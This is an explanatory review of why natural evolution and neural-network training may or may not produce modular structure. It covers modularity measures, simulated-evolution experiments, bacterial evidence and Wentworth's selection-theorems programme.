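# Why evolution, and perhaps gradient descent, produces modular systems

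## What modularity is, how it is measured, and why it is a puzzle

Modularity is the degree to which a system divides into modules, which are parts whose elements interact much more with one another than with the rest of the system. Biologists find modules in cells, bodies and brains, and engineers build them on purpose. It is an open question why a process that rewards only performance would produce them. The question applies to natural evolution and to the training of AI models, whose inner workings would be much easier to understand if they had separable parts.

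*Evolution of Modularity* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, draws on a textbook by the systems biologist Uri Alon to present a puzzle: organisms are modular at many scales, but the designs that simulated evolution produces are not. Subunits of a protein keep their function when a biologist fuses them to another protein. A bacterium with a different receptor circuit will follow a different chemical. Changes to particular genes can turn a fly's antennae into legs. Of the designs from simulated evolution, Wentworth writes that "they're a mess". A team he mentored at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, including Lucius Bushnaq, made the same point in the *Introduction* to its project. Humans have a separate heart and liver rather than one "heartliver", while neural networks from simulated evolution are blobs in which everything connects to everything. Biology has exceptions, such as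 the ribosome, the structure that assembles proteins in a cell. Most of its pieces have no obvious function of their own.

### Why selection should undo modules

In this literature, a network is a set of nodes with connections between some of them. The nodes may be genes that regulate one another, nerve cells, or the units of an artificial neural network. An artificial unit, usually called a neuron, multiplies each incoming number by an adjustable weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function. One common function outputs zero whenever the total is negative.

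Simulated evolution usually means a genetic algorithm. The program starts with a population of random designs and scores each one on a task. It then discards the worst and copies the best with random mutations, often combining parts of two parents, and repeats the process over many generations. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual way to train neural networks, works on a single network. It measures the network's error on a random batch of examples, calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce that error, and moves all the weights a small step in those directions. In their basic form, both methods evaluate a network only by its outputs, so being modular doesn't in itself improve its score.

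Nadav Kashtan and Alon's *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), which started much of this work, gave a reason to expect that modular designs won't last once they appear. A modular design typically has many possible extra connections that would break its modularity and also raise its fitness. Selection keeps these connections as mutation supplies them, and the modules dissolve.

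In a network of ten modules with ten nodes each, 450 pairs of nodes lie within a module and 4,500 pairs span two modules, so a mutation that connects two nodes at random links different modules ten times out of eleven. Most of those connections will be useless or harmful, but a few good ones are enough for selection to act on. If designs are scored only on their outputs, selection does not favour replacing those connections later with an equally good modular design.

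If this argument is right, modularity in organisms needs a cause that simple simulations leave out. Kashtan and Alon proposed modularly varying goals, a regime in which the goal keeps changing but each version combines the same subgoals. Wentworth, Bushnaq and others have since looked for selection theorems, which are results about the internal structure that systems tend to have when selected for doing well in some class of environments. Any such theorem needs a definition of modularity, which has turned out to be hard to find.

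### Q and its rescaled version

The standard measure comes from the study of networks in general. Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced it in 2004, and it scores a particular way of dividing a network into modules. In the form that Fortunato and Barthélemy's *Resolution limit in community detection* (2007) uses, it is

$$Q = \sum_{s} \left[ \frac{l_s}{L} - \left( \frac{d_s}{2L} \right)^2 \right]$$

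Here the sum runs over the modules s, L is the number of connections in the network, l_s is the number with both ends inside module s, and d_s is the module's total degree, which is the sum of the number of connections at each of its nodes. The first term is the share of all connections that lie inside the module, and the second is the share expected by chance. The network has 2L connection ends, and d_s of them are in the module, so a connection that joins two ends at random lies inside the module with a probability of about (d_s/2L)².

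Take two triangles with a single connection between them. There are seven connections in all, three inside each triangle. Each triangle has two nodes of degree 2 and one of degree 3, which makes d_s = 7. With each triangle as a module,

$$Q = 2\left[\frac{3}{7} - \left(\frac{7}{14}\right)^2\right] = \frac{6}{7} - \frac{1}{2} \approx 0.36$$

If the whole network counts as one module, then l_s = 7 and d_s = 14, so Q = 1 − 1 = 0. The subtraction is there because, without it, treating the whole network as one module would always get the top score. A division that cuts across both triangles can score below zero. The Q of a network is the highest Q of any of its divisions.

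That maximum is a poor guide on its own, because even random networks can score high, as Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral showed in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* (2004). They considered 200 nodes in which each pair has a 2% chance of a connection. An arbitrary division into seven equal modules would put about 8 connections inside each. But there are so many possible divisions that one of them typically has about 36 inside each, which gives a Q of roughly 0.49, higher than that of the two triangles. The effect depends on how sparse the network is. Large random networks with an average of at most about one connection per node have a Q close to 1, because they fall into many small fragments (McDiarmid and Skerman, *Modularity and random graphs*, 2025). As the average grows without limit, Q falls towards 0, roughly as one over the square root of the average.

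Kashtan and Alon therefore rescaled the measure:

$$Q_m = \frac{Q - Q_{\text{rand}}}{Q_{\max} - Q_{\text{rand}}}$$

Q_rand is the average Q of randomised versions of the network, and Q_max is the highest Q possible for a network whose nodes have the same numbers of connections as the original. A random network scores about 0 and the most modular one scores 1. For real networks, they reported 0.54 for gene regulation in the bacterium *E. coli*, 0.54 for the nerve cells of the worm *C. elegans*, and 0.58 for a human signalling network. These scores quantify the biological half of Wentworth's contrast.

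A high Qm rules out chance wiring but does not show that selection favoured modules. *In Search of the Biological Significance of Modular Structures in Protein Networks* (Wang and Zhang, 2007) treats the modules in protein networks as a possible by-product of other evolutionary processes, much as random duplication and mutation of genes could produce some of the small recurring patterns in gene networks. Wang and Zhang accept that a cell's functions are organised in modules, but leave open whether selection favoured that organisation.

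The division with the highest Q can also merge small modules in a large network, a problem known as the resolution limit, which Fortunato and Barthélemy identified. Suppose the two triangles, still connected to each other, form a separate piece of a larger network. By McDiarmid and Skerman's version of the result, once the whole network has 25 or more connections, the division with the highest Q always merges the triangles into one module. Without the single connection between them, which might be only an error in the data, the best division always separates them. The value of Q barely changes, since deleting one of L connections changes it by less than 2/L. Comparing the scores of two networks is therefore safer than trusting the particular modules the calculation finds.

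### Why Q fits neural networks badly

All of this assumes that the network is a graph, fully described by its connections. A neural network is more than a graph, and Bushnaq's team used Q only "for lack of a better one". To apply Q, a researcher first has to turn the trained network into a graph with a strength for each connection. Some researchers take the strengths from the weights and others from how much neurons are active together, but according to the *Introduction*, none of these choices is uniquely justified. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) reports two kinds of Q for the same network, a structural one from the weights and a functional one from the correlations between neurons' activities.

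The team's main objection to the weight-based version is that weights don't measure the flow of information. Suppose a neuron sends the same signal along two routes that end at the same place with opposite signs. The signals cancel and nothing gets through, yet Q counts every connection on the way. Q also ignores biases. If a neuron has a bias of −10 and its inputs never add up to more than 5, it never switches on. It may have large weights in and out, perhaps linking two supposed modules, and Q gives the same score as if the neuron were active, even though no information passes through it.

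The team wanted to measure modularity by communication, so that a system counts as modular if much less information passes between its parts than within them. Information theory measures this in bits. Suppose a neuron responds only to whether its incoming signal is above zero. If the signal is positive for half of all inputs, the neuron receives one bit per input. If it is positive for nine inputs out of ten, the neuron receives only 0.469 bits per input on average. The number of decimal places in the signal doesn't affect either figure.

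The obvious candidate is mutual information, which is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells you about another:

$$I(B;C) = \sum_{b,c} P(b)\,P(c \mid b)\,\log_2 \frac{P(c \mid b)}{P(c)}$$

This fails too. The team's example is a network that counts the ducks in a picture and, in a completely separate track, counts the shadows. Many of the shadows in the training pictures belong to ducks, so the two counts rise and fall together, and the mutual information between the tracks is high even though no signal passes between them. The functional version of Q has the same weakness because it relies on activity correlations.

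Subtracting whatever both parts share with the input causes the opposite error, because it can hide a real dependence between them. Suppose the input is 345,789. Part B divides it by three to get 115,263, and part C adds that to the input to get 461,052. C uses B's result, but the input fully determines that result. Once the input is known, B's output adds no information in the technical sense, so the corrected measure is zero. This problem was already known outside AI. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing et al., 2012) had argued that neither mutual information nor conditional mutual information measures causal strength in general.

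### Measuring by intervention

The team's way out, in 2022, was to interfere with the network. Run it over the training data and record how often B takes each of its values. Then run it again, but this time set B by hand, drawing from those same values at the usual frequencies and ignoring what the input would have produced. Record how C responds. The formula is the one for mutual information with a "do" added, the standard notation for setting a variable instead of merely observing it:

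$$I(B \to C) = \sum_{b,c} P(b)\,P(c \mid \mathrm{do}(B{=}b))\,\log_2 \frac{P(c \mid \mathrm{do}(B{=}b))}{P(c)}$$

Altering the duck track doesn't change the shadow track, so the fraction equals 1 and its logarithm is 0. The measure therefore correctly indicates no exchange between the two.

The idea had precedents. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) describes an "information flow", defined earlier by Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani, whose formula is almost the same as the 2022 one. *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory* (2020) perturbs deep networks and follows the causal influence from layer to layer during training. Ay and Polani compare C's response to each setting of B with its average response over all the settings, while the 2022 formula uses a plain P(c) instead of that average. The difference matters if, for example, the input is a random bit,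 B copies it, and C outputs 1 only if B and the input differ. In ordinary running C is always 0. If B is instead set at random, C is 1 half the time, so the 2022 formula divides by zero if P(c) refers to ordinary running. Ay and Polani's version is hardly better, since it gives zero bits even though C depends on B, because C is equally likely to be 0 or 1 at either setting of B.

The team acknowledged that the proposal was provisional. It had no proof, and it had tried the formula only on a thought experiment with coin tosses. It did not know how to extend the measure to parts that span several layers and send signals both ways. To turn the formula into a measure of modularity, the team sketched a further step, which is to split the network in two in every possible way, measure the exchange across each split, and divide the average by the smallest value. A network of only 20 neurons has 524,287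 such splits, so in practice one would have to sample them or search using a proxy that takes less computation. Uneven splits would also need a correction, because a part with very few neurons sends little information whatever the design. The team did not say which correction to use.

The least certain part of the 2022 proposal was which values to give B. This question remains unsettled in experiments on language models. The simplest intervention is to set neurons to zero, but *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this, arguing that zeros lie outside the model's normal operating range and can harm performance for reasons unrelated to what the neurons do. It instead replaces each chosen neuron's activation with that neuron's value on a different input, which is similar to the 2022 suggestion of using B's own usual values.

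### Neurons or combinations of neurons

The team also came to doubt that modules are groups of neurons. Single neurons in trained networks often respond to several unrelated things. The natural units might instead be directions in the space of activations, which are fixed weighted combinations of many neurons. These combinations can vary independently even though every neuron contributes to all of them. A set of such directions spans a subspace. In 2022 this idea was speculation at the end of the proposal, but there is now direct evidence for it.

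Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, used a test from neuroscience called double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs task A and spares task B, and damage to another part does the reverse. They trained recurrent networks, which process inputs over time, on 11 cognitive tasks. They then took two tasks with no computation in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger.

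In networks with the softplus activation function, the two tasks used largely separate neurons, and removing either group gave a clear double dissociation, with a score of 0.59. Networks with tanh activations scored 0.00 by the same method, and searching for a better way to assign neurons to tasks raised that only to 0.08. The tanh networks also separated the tasks, but across neurons that served both. When Saha and colleagues removed subspaces instead of neurons, these networks scored 0.37 if the subspaces had to be at right angles and 0.47 if they could be slanted.

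We would expect some of that rise anyway, because a method that can combine neurons freely has more ways to find a separation than one that can only sort them, although Saha and colleagues did test their subspaces on data they had not used to find them. The result is a problem for Q because its nodes are the neurons, so it can give a low score to a network whose computations are largely separate.

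## Four explanations tested in simulated evolution and in bacteria

In 2022 Bushnaq's team surveyed the biological literature and found four main explanations for modularity: goals that vary in a modular way, specialisation, tasks that a non-modular network cannot do, and a penalty on connections. Most of the evidence comes from simulated evolution of small networks. Biologists have also looked for the effect of varying goals in bacteria by comparing species from stable and changeable habitats.

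### Modularly varying goals

Kashtan and Alon evolved logic circuits, which are networks of simple gates that turn true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output. One of their goals had four inputs:

$$(X \text{ XOR } Y) \text{ AND } (Z \text{ XOR } W)$$

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Every 20 generations, Kashtan and Alon changed the AND to an OR, or back again. Both goals need the same two XORs and differ only in how they combine them. But the correct answer differs for 8 of the 16 input combinations, so a circuit that is perfect at one goal gets half its answers wrong when the goal changes.

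Under these varying goals, the circuits' rescaled modularity score, Qm, reached 0.54, compared with 0.12 under a fixed goal. The modules matched the subgoals, and after each switch of goal, a circuit needed only two rewired connections to perform perfectly again. Evolution was also faster, finding a perfect solution in about 1,400 generations (70 periods of 20 generations), compared with 9,000 under a fixed goal.

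Kashtan and Alon propose that repeatedly changing the goal moves the population to a region of possible networks where good solutions to both goals lie close together, and that networks in this region seem to be modular. Under a fixed goal, selection does not push the population there.

In one control, the goals changed at random, without shared subgoals, and no modules appeared, so change alone is not enough to produce them. In another, Kashtan and Alon put modular circuits under a fixed goal, with some pressure to be small, and the modules decayed. If organisms are modular because their goals changed while sharing subgoals, those goals must have kept changing.

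The same paper includes a neural network experiment called the retina task. The network receives eight pixels as input and must detect certain patterns in the left and right halves. The goal alternates between "a pattern on both sides" and "a pattern on either side". The effect was smaller here, with a Qm of 0.35 under varying goals and 0.15 under a fixed one.

Bushnaq's team tried to reproduce the retina result in 2022 and failed. Its networks stayed non-modular under both fixed and varying goals, across many mutation rates, population sizes and ways of choosing parents. The team used a simpler rule for choosing parents than the original study did, and it had not yet tried the logic circuits, where the original effect was larger. Still, it argued that an effect as general as Kashtan and Alon suggested shouldn't depend on such details.

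The team proposed that repeatedly switching between the same two goals may select a tangled network that happens to be tuned to that one switch. Modular networks would handle unfamiliar changes better, but nothing in the experiment rewards that. One remedy would be to keep the subgoals but never repeat a combination of them. The team also mentioned that its search may have failed to find the modular solutions.

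*The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) had earlier used the same retina task and the same two goals, with mutations similar to Kashtan and Alon's. In one version, which only switched the goal back and forth, the networks became modular when the switches were frequent enough. If repeated switching favoured tangled networks tuned to the switch, these networks should have been tangled too. So the effect does not seem specific to the 2005 program, although it may be easy to lose.

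Shin and MacCarthy (2015), in *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, tried the two logic goals in a model of ten genes that regulate one another. They switched goals every 50 generations and saw no increase in modularity. But the average share of correct answers never rose above 0.75. The AND goal is true for only 4 of the 16 inputs, so always answering "false" also scores 0.75, as does always answering "true" on the OR goal. On average, then, the networks did no better than one that ignores its inputs, and we wouldn't expect modules for subgoals they had not solved.

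### Specialisation

Varying goals may be the wrong explanation for much of the modularity in biology, even if they produce modules in a computer. Flies and other insects share a modular gene network that lays out the segments of the body. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010), in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, doubt that fluctuating demands on a fly's segments keep this network modular. They propose instead that modules arise when a single network has to produce several patterns of gene activity, for example in different parts of the body.

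Their model has ten genes, each either active or inactive, which switch one another on and off until the pattern of activity settles. They selected networks that settled reliably into one pattern for 500 generations, then networks that could produce both that pattern and a new one, depending on the starting conditions, for another 1,500. Five genes had the same state in both patterns, and the other five had opposite states.

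Modularity rose in most of the 200 populations. The five constant genes tended to end up in one module and the five changing genes in another. Selection removes connections between the two groups because they usually either disturb a gene that should stay the same or hold back one that should change. In further runs, the higher modularity lasted for at least 10,000 generations, although the demands on the network never changed.

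Modularity did not increase when Espinosa-Soto and Wagner kept selecting for the first pattern alone. It also did not increase when all ten genes differed between the patterns, even though every population evolved networks that could produce both. Adding a third pattern, which split the genes into more groups, produced more modules. The modular networks also acquired a new pattern faster when it combined existing states of their modules than when it was random. Modules can therefore make later adaptation easier without having evolved for that purpose.

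The size of the effect is harder to judge. One example network they show has a rescaled score of 0.7, while an example from before the second pattern scores −0.1. But on their scale, 1 is the score of the most modular of 1,000 random networks, whereas Kashtan and Alon used the theoretical maximum. The network that scored 0.7 was therefore less modular than the most modular random one.

Bushnaq's team regarded varying goals as a special case of specialisation and had no plans to test specialisation separately. The two differ, though, because a population under varying goals adapts to each change by mutation, while a specialised network already contains every response and can switch between them without mutation.

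Shin and MacCarthy also built several models that mixed features of Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's design with their own, for instance by alternating the target patterns instead of requiring both at once, or by letting gene activity vary continuously. None of these models evolved greater modularity. Shin and MacCarthy concluded that modularity evolves only under very specific conditions, and suggested that the most biologically important condition may be whether networks have to withstand disturbances from the environment or from mutation.

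### Tasks that a tangled network cannot do

Selection could also favour modularity directly if some useful adaptation were practically impossible without it. For example, when a network learns to classify two unrelated pictures at once, it tends to form useless connections between the two tasks, and these are hard to remove afterwards. An organism whose genes laid down two separate networks from the start would avoid this problem.

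The 2022 survey objected that in experiments of this kind the researchers had chosen the modular layout themselves. Such experiments show that a modular layout can help, but the hard part is explaining how evolution would find one. The explanation also predicts that tangled networks will fail at some tasks, but the original puzzle is that simulated evolution keeps producing tangled networks that work. The retina task doesn't require modules. When Clune and colleagues deliberately searched for good networks of every kind, they found perfect ones at both high and low modularity.

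### Connection costs

Tangled and modular networks can do equally well, so a small additional pressure might determine which kind evolves. Connections take material to build and energy to run, and long ones cause delays. Neuroscientists had suggested that selection for less wiring might produce modules as a side effect, and Clune and colleagues tested this in simulated evolution.

They evolved networks on the fixed "both sides" version of the retina task, with 1,000 networks per population, 25,000 generations and 50 runs per condition. In one condition, selection favoured only performance. In the other, it also favoured a low connection cost, defined as the sum of the squared lengths of all connections, with the nodes placed to minimise that sum. To keep performance more important, they took the cost into account only 25% of the time.

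| Median result, or share of runs | Performance only | Performance and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity (Q, not rescaled) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Share of correct answers | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% of runs | 56% of runs |
| One node solves the left half and another the right | 0% of runs | 39% of runs |

The difference in Q alone would be weak evidence, because Clune and colleagues found that even among random networks, those with low connection costs are more modular than those with high ones. A connection cost also raised Q on a task that doesn't divide into parts, which was to report whether any four pixels were on. The last two rows of the table are more convincing, because they show that the modules often corresponded to the two halves of the problem.

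The results were similar when the penalty was based on the number of connections instead of their length, and when the positions of the inputs were shuffled. Replacing the penalty with a random number did not produce the effect. Networks with perfect scores and low penalties are mostly modular, while those with perfect scores and high penalties can be modular or not, so selecting for low penalties moves the population towards modular networks. It also leaves fewer connections to get right, which may be why these networks performed better.

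Networks that evolved with a connection cost also adapted faster. Clune and colleagues took perfect networks from both conditions and changed the goal from "both sides" to "either side". Networks that had evolved with the cost, which still applied after the change, typically needed 3 generations to become perfect again, and the others needed 65. When the goal changed from "either side" to "both sides", the figures were 12 and 222.5. Lower connection costs help immediately, whereas easier adaptation helps only when the environment changes. Clune and colleagues therefore suggest that connection costs might create the first modules, which selection for adaptability could then strengthen.

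In their experiments, a cost with a fixed goal produced about as much modularity as varying goals did at best, and combining the two produced more than either alone. Costs compare favourably mainly because their effect doesn't depend on how often the goal changes.

Wentworth doubted that connection costs explain most of the modularity in biology. If these costs were such a strong constraint, organisms should spend much of their resources on connections. The human brain may do so, but a bacterium needs few resources to make signalling molecules. He also thought that modularity seems too widespread to depend on a mechanism that needs a delicate balance, since too low a cost has no effect and too high a cost removes useful connections.

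The simulations partly address the point about balance, since the results held when selection took the cost into account every time instead of a quarter of the time. However, the algorithm that Clune and colleagues used keeps a range of compromises between performance and cost, so a high cost cannot easily drive out the best performers. Natural selection may not preserve such a range. On the point about resources, Clune and colleagues suggest that gene and protein networks have their own costs, such as limited room for regulatory proteins to bind to DNA, but they leave this for future work.

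Bushnaq's team thought that locality, a related idea, fitted biology better. Cells mostly influence their neighbours, through chemical and mechanical signals, so a group of cells that has to interact closely can't spread throughout the body. Locality would help explain organs even if each signal used almost no resources. It is less useful for explaining the chemistry inside a bacterium, where small molecules can diffuse through the whole cell.

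### How mutations change connections

Another possibility is that the simulations model mutation unrealistically. Most of them mutate a connection by adding a random amount to its strength. Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013) argue in *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* that multiplying the strength by a random amount is more realistic. Mutations change the energy with which molecules bind by roughly additive amounts, and binding strength depends exponentially on that energy, so a mutation roughly multiplies the strength.

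For example, when two numbers have to add up to 1, populations with additive mutations spread out over all the pairs that work, such as 0.3 and 0.7. Multiplicative mutations barely change a number close to zero, so weak connections tend to stay weak and populations gather near 0 and 1 instead.

Friedlander and colleagues then evolved a network with two layers of connections, in which signals act on regulators and regulators act on genes. If the matrices B and A hold the strengths of the connections in these two layers, the goal is

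$$AB = G$$

where G specifies how each signal should affect each gene. Suppose each signal should affect only its own gene, so that G is the identity matrix. Infinitely many tangled networks achieve this, since any invertible A works if B is its inverse. Additive mutations led to tangled solutions of this kind. Multiplicative mutations led to separate tracks from each signal to its gene, with a fixed goal and no cost for connections.

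Losing connections more often does not fully explain this. When Clune and colleagues made mutations that deleted a connection ten times as likely as those that added one, the networks kept as many connections and did not become modular. Multiplicative mutations, by contrast, produced modules even when they were as likely to strengthen a connection as to weaken it. But they do so only if selection is not too strict; otherwise the population gets stuck in tangled solutions. They were also tested on a goal that is easy to separate, because each signal has its own output, whereas the retina task has to combine both halves into one answer.

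### Evidence from bacteria

If varying goals produce modules in nature, species from changeable habitats should be more modular than species from stable ones. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (Parter, Kashtan and Alon, 2007) tested this on 117 species of bacteria. In a metabolic network, the nodes are chemicals, and two are connected if a reaction turns one into the other. The paper ranked the bacteria's habitats in six classes, from living only with a host, where conditions are most stable, to living in soil.

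Qm was higher in bacteria from more variable habitats, with a correlation of 0.63. Part of this was due to size, because bacteria in variable habitats also have larger metabolic networks. When Parter and colleagues reduced every network to 60 chemicals, the correlation was still 0.59, but a statistical correction for size lowered it to 0.24. At 0.24, habitat variability would explain only about 6% of the variation in Qm that size does not. Three of the six habitat classes had only 12 species in total, so the result mainly compares 35 species that always live with a host and 70 from more variable habitats.

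In *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?*, Takemoto (2013) repeated the analysis for 115 of the species with a newer database of reactions and found almost no correlation (−0.03). The same method gave a correlation of 0.31 with an older version of the database, so the newer data caused the drop. Even the older result may be lower than 0.63 because Takemoto counted a connection only if carbon atoms passed from one chemical to the other, and used a rank correlation.

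The update had added many reactions. For bacteria that live only with a host, these tended to form whole pathways with new chemicals, which did little to reduce modularity. For bacteria from variable habitats, more of the new connections linked chemicals already in the network, and modularity fell. Takemoto offers this account as speculation, but it fits the finding that modularity dropped more in species where a larger share of the new connections linked old chemicals. The original pattern may therefore have come from gaps in what biologists knew about each species.

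In a larger set of 383 species, Takemoto found lower modularity in bacteria that need oxygen and in those that live in extreme heat, but these differences were also small. He does not rule out an effect of habitat, and argues that testing for one requires a better measure of how much habitats vary.

Even a solid correlation would not show that varying goals are the cause. A habitat can vary a lot without varying in a modular way. And as Espinosa-Soto and Wagner point out, bacteria usually cope with a new environment by switching genes on and off rather than through mutations. Bacteria in changeable habitats therefore need several patterns of activity from the same genes, so specialisation predicts the same correlation.

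A comparison of two related species comes closer to showing a mechanism. *E. coli*, which moves between its host and the outside world, has separate pathways for making the amino acid histidine and for making purines, which are components of DNA. Both pathways produce the same intermediate chemical. *Buchnera*, which lives inside aphids and supplies them with amino acids, always has to make histidine, so its purine pathway can rely on the histidine pathway for that chemical. Parter and colleagues note that *Buchnera* has partly merged the two pathways and so needs fewer enzymes. Kashtan and Alon's circuits similarly lost their modularity once their goal stopped changing. But this is only one pair of species, and bacteria that live inside insects also lose genes by chance because their populations are small and isolated.

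## Selection theorems: attempts to derive modularity mathematically

A simulation shows how one kind of selection affects one kind of network. In *Selection Theorems* (2021), Wentworth proposed a programme for finding results that hold much more widely. He focused on agents, meaning systems that choose actions to achieve goals, and asked what kind of object a goal is, what information goes into it, and what kind of object holds an agent's picture of the world. A selection theorem would partly answer these questions for any system that survives selection in some broad class of environments.

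The selection can also be non-biological. *Understanding Selection Theorems*, an introduction to Wentworth's idea, gives the examples of a researcher who scraps some designs and keeps others, and traders who go bankrupt if they trade badly. Training a neural network is also a form of selection. Nobody designs the internal structure of a trained network, but a selection theorem would let researchers predict something about that structure before examining it.

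In a review posted under Wentworth's essay, DragonGod compared the hoped-for results to the theorem that any method of sorting n items by comparing pairs needs at least about n log n comparisons in the worst case, whatever computer it runs on. DragonGod also thought the programme should cover every product of optimisation, because a language model trained only to predict text may not be an agent in the usual sense.

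Some selection theorems already existed, such as coherence theorems, which show that an agent that can't be exploited through a series of bets behaves as if it maximised expected utility. But these theorems describe the agent's behaviour, not its internal structure. In a follow-up, *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), Wentworth wrote that the most interesting problem was whether evolved agents have separate modules for their goals, their model of the world and their search for good actions. Modularity in general looked like a promising first step, because simulations had shown an effect that no general theorem explained.

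He expected progress to come from studying two properties of the solutions that selection finds. A solution is robust if it still works after a small change in the environment, and broad if it still works after a small change in its own parameters. Arguments from varying goals rely on robustness, and arguments about SGD rely mostly on breadth.

### A model with an exact solution

The most complete mathematical account of varying goals is older than Wentworth's programme. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, replaced the logic circuits of 2005 with a matrix A, which turns a list of input numbers v into a list of outputs Av. A goal consists of one or more inputs and the output u that each should produce. The fitness of a matrix is

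$$F(A) = F_0 - \varepsilon \sum_{i,j} a_{ij}^2 - \sum_{k} \lVert A v_k - u_k \rVert^2$$

The last term penalises wrong outputs, and the middle term adds a small penalty for large entries. A matrix is modular if it divides into blocks, so that each group of outputs depends only on its own group of inputs.

In the smallest case, A has two rows and two columns. The first goal is to turn (1, 1) into (1, 1), and the second is to turn (1, −1) into (1, −1). The first goal requires only that each row of A add up to 1, which infinitely many matrices achieve. Two of them are

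$$A_{\text{tangled}} = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_{\text{modular}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The tangled matrix has a cost of ε and the modular one has a cost of 2ε, so selection for the first goal alone favours the tangled one. This is because the cost depends on the squares of the entries, which gives two connections of strength ½ a lower total cost than one of strength 1. In Clune and colleagues' simulations, connection costs depended on the number or length of connections instead, and favoured modules.

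The second goal also has a tangled best solution. But the modular matrix is the only one that satisfies both goals, and alternating between them leads to it quickly. We can see why by plotting the first row of A as a point on a plane. The points that satisfy the first goal form a line, and fitness along that line is almost flat, like the top of a ridge. Kashtan and colleagues assume that A moves uphill at a speed proportional to the slope. The point climbs onto the ridge quickly, then creeps along it towards (½, ½), because only the small cost pushes it that way.

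The ridge for the second goal runs at right angles to the first. When the goal switches, the direction that was almost flat becomes steep, and the point moves quickly to where the ridges cross, at (1, 0), which is the first row of the modular matrix.

By the formula, the distance to the best solution shrinks at a rate of 2ε in the slow direction under a fixed goal, and at a rate of 2 + 2ε in every direction under rapid alternation. With ε = 0.01, the distance in the slow direction falls by about two thirds in 50 units of time under a fixed goal and in half a unit under alternating goals. The speed-up grows as ε shrinks and the fixed goal becomes slower to solve, which agrees with the simulations, where variation gave a larger speed-up for harder goals. If the goal stops changing, the matrix drifts back to the tangled solution over a time of about 1/ε.

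The result extends to larger matrices. With N inputs, a fixed goal that specifies fewer than N independent input-output pairs always leaves some slow directions, but several goals that together specify N independent pairs remove them all. In one example with three inputs, the modular solution has a penalty of 5ε and the best non-modular one has a penalty of 3.7ε, yet alternating goals still lead to the modular solution.

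However, the proof assumes that the goals share a modular solution. Two random goals in a larger system usually have no solution in common, so the matrix ends up moving around the region where the two sets of solutions come closest, and it performs badly on both goals. When non-modular goals do share a solution, alternating between them also speeds up evolution, but towards a non-modular matrix. In this model, then, alternation selects whatever solution the goals share, which is modular only if the goals themselves are modular.

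Varying the goal may not be essential. When the goal switches very quickly, the model is equivalent to one with a fixed goal that contains all the input-output pairs. The logic circuits of 2005 were different, because no single circuit could satisfy both goals. Kashtan and colleagues come closer to that case with two goals whose modular solutions differ slightly. The matrix then becomes modular and moves between the two solutions at each switch, provided the goals switch slowly enough for it to make that short move but too quickly for it to drift to a non-modular solution.

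### Fewer parameters to search

Bushnaq's team wanted an argument that would cover neural networks. They first had to define a modular change of goal, because earlier work had relied on people's judgement to recognise shared subgoals. Suppose training alternates between two measures of error, L₁ and L₂. The team called this change modular if some network that does well on L₁ has the same parameters as some network that does well on L₂, except inside a single module. In the retina task, for example, the detectors for the left and right halves could stay the same while a small final part changed from "and" to "or".

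The team then argued that modular networks adapt faster because fewer of their parameters have to change. If the module that has to change contains a tenth of the parameters, the search has a tenth as many dimensions. In a non-modular network, almost all the parameters might have to change, because it is hard to alter one behaviour without disturbing the others. The team guessed that the time gradient descent takes near a good solution scales somewhere between √D and D, where D is the number of parameters. If so, searching a tenth as many parameters would make adaptation about three to ten times faster. But gradient descent moves every parameter that affects the error, including those in modules that were already right, so it doesn't confine the search to the module that has to change.

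A commenter found a problem with the definition. Large networks often have far more parameters than a task needs. If 10% of them would be enough, one can build two networks, one for each goal, that both use the same 10% and leave the other 90% unused and identical. The networks differ in only one part, so the change of goal counts as modular even if the two goals have nothing in common. The team accepted this objection but did not settle on a fix.

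The definition also does not rule out the tangled networks that the team suspected after its failed replication, which are tuned to one repeated switch. It guarantees that a modular pair of networks exists, but some tangled pair might need even less change. This is a serious worry because, in the 2009 model, alternation leads towards the place where the two sets of solutions are closest, and in a large network there is no general reason for that place to be modular.

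The team's remedy was to avoid repeating goals, an approach it called randomly sampled modularly varying goals. In one proposed experiment, a network receives pictures of two handwritten digits, M₁ and M₂, and has to output aM₁ + bM₂. The numbers a and b change from time to time, and the network learns about them only through its errors. A network that recognises each digit separately would need to adjust only its last step after each change, while a non-modular network could not be tuned in advance to a change that had never happened. The team warned that training might fail under such random switches. In 2022, no proof or experimental result supported the idea.

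The argument also requires the goals that organisms face to vary in a modular way. For example, temperature and terrain can change independently, so an animal might evolve separate systems for controlling its heat and for moving around. Wentworth derives this modular variation from his natural abstraction hypothesis, which is itself a conjecture. It holds that the parts of the world affect one another mainly through a few summary quantities, and that many kinds of minds would learn to think in terms of those quantities.

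### Broad minima

Neural networks usually train on a single goal. The random batches in SGD differ, but they all come from the same task. If SGD produces modules, the reason may therefore be broad minima rather than varying goals. A broad minimum is a solution whose error stays low when its weights change slightly. Such solutions take up more of the space of possible weights, so training should find them more easily.

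Wentworth gave an informal argument that modular solutions are broad. A module may have many internal parameters but affect the rest of the system through only a few variables, so there should be many ways to change those parameters without changing what the rest of the system receives. A commenter on the team's work objected that this is equally true of a completely tangled network if the whole network is treated as a single module. One person who replied conceded that dividing the network in two even seems to add a constraint, because both parts have to behave in a particular way.

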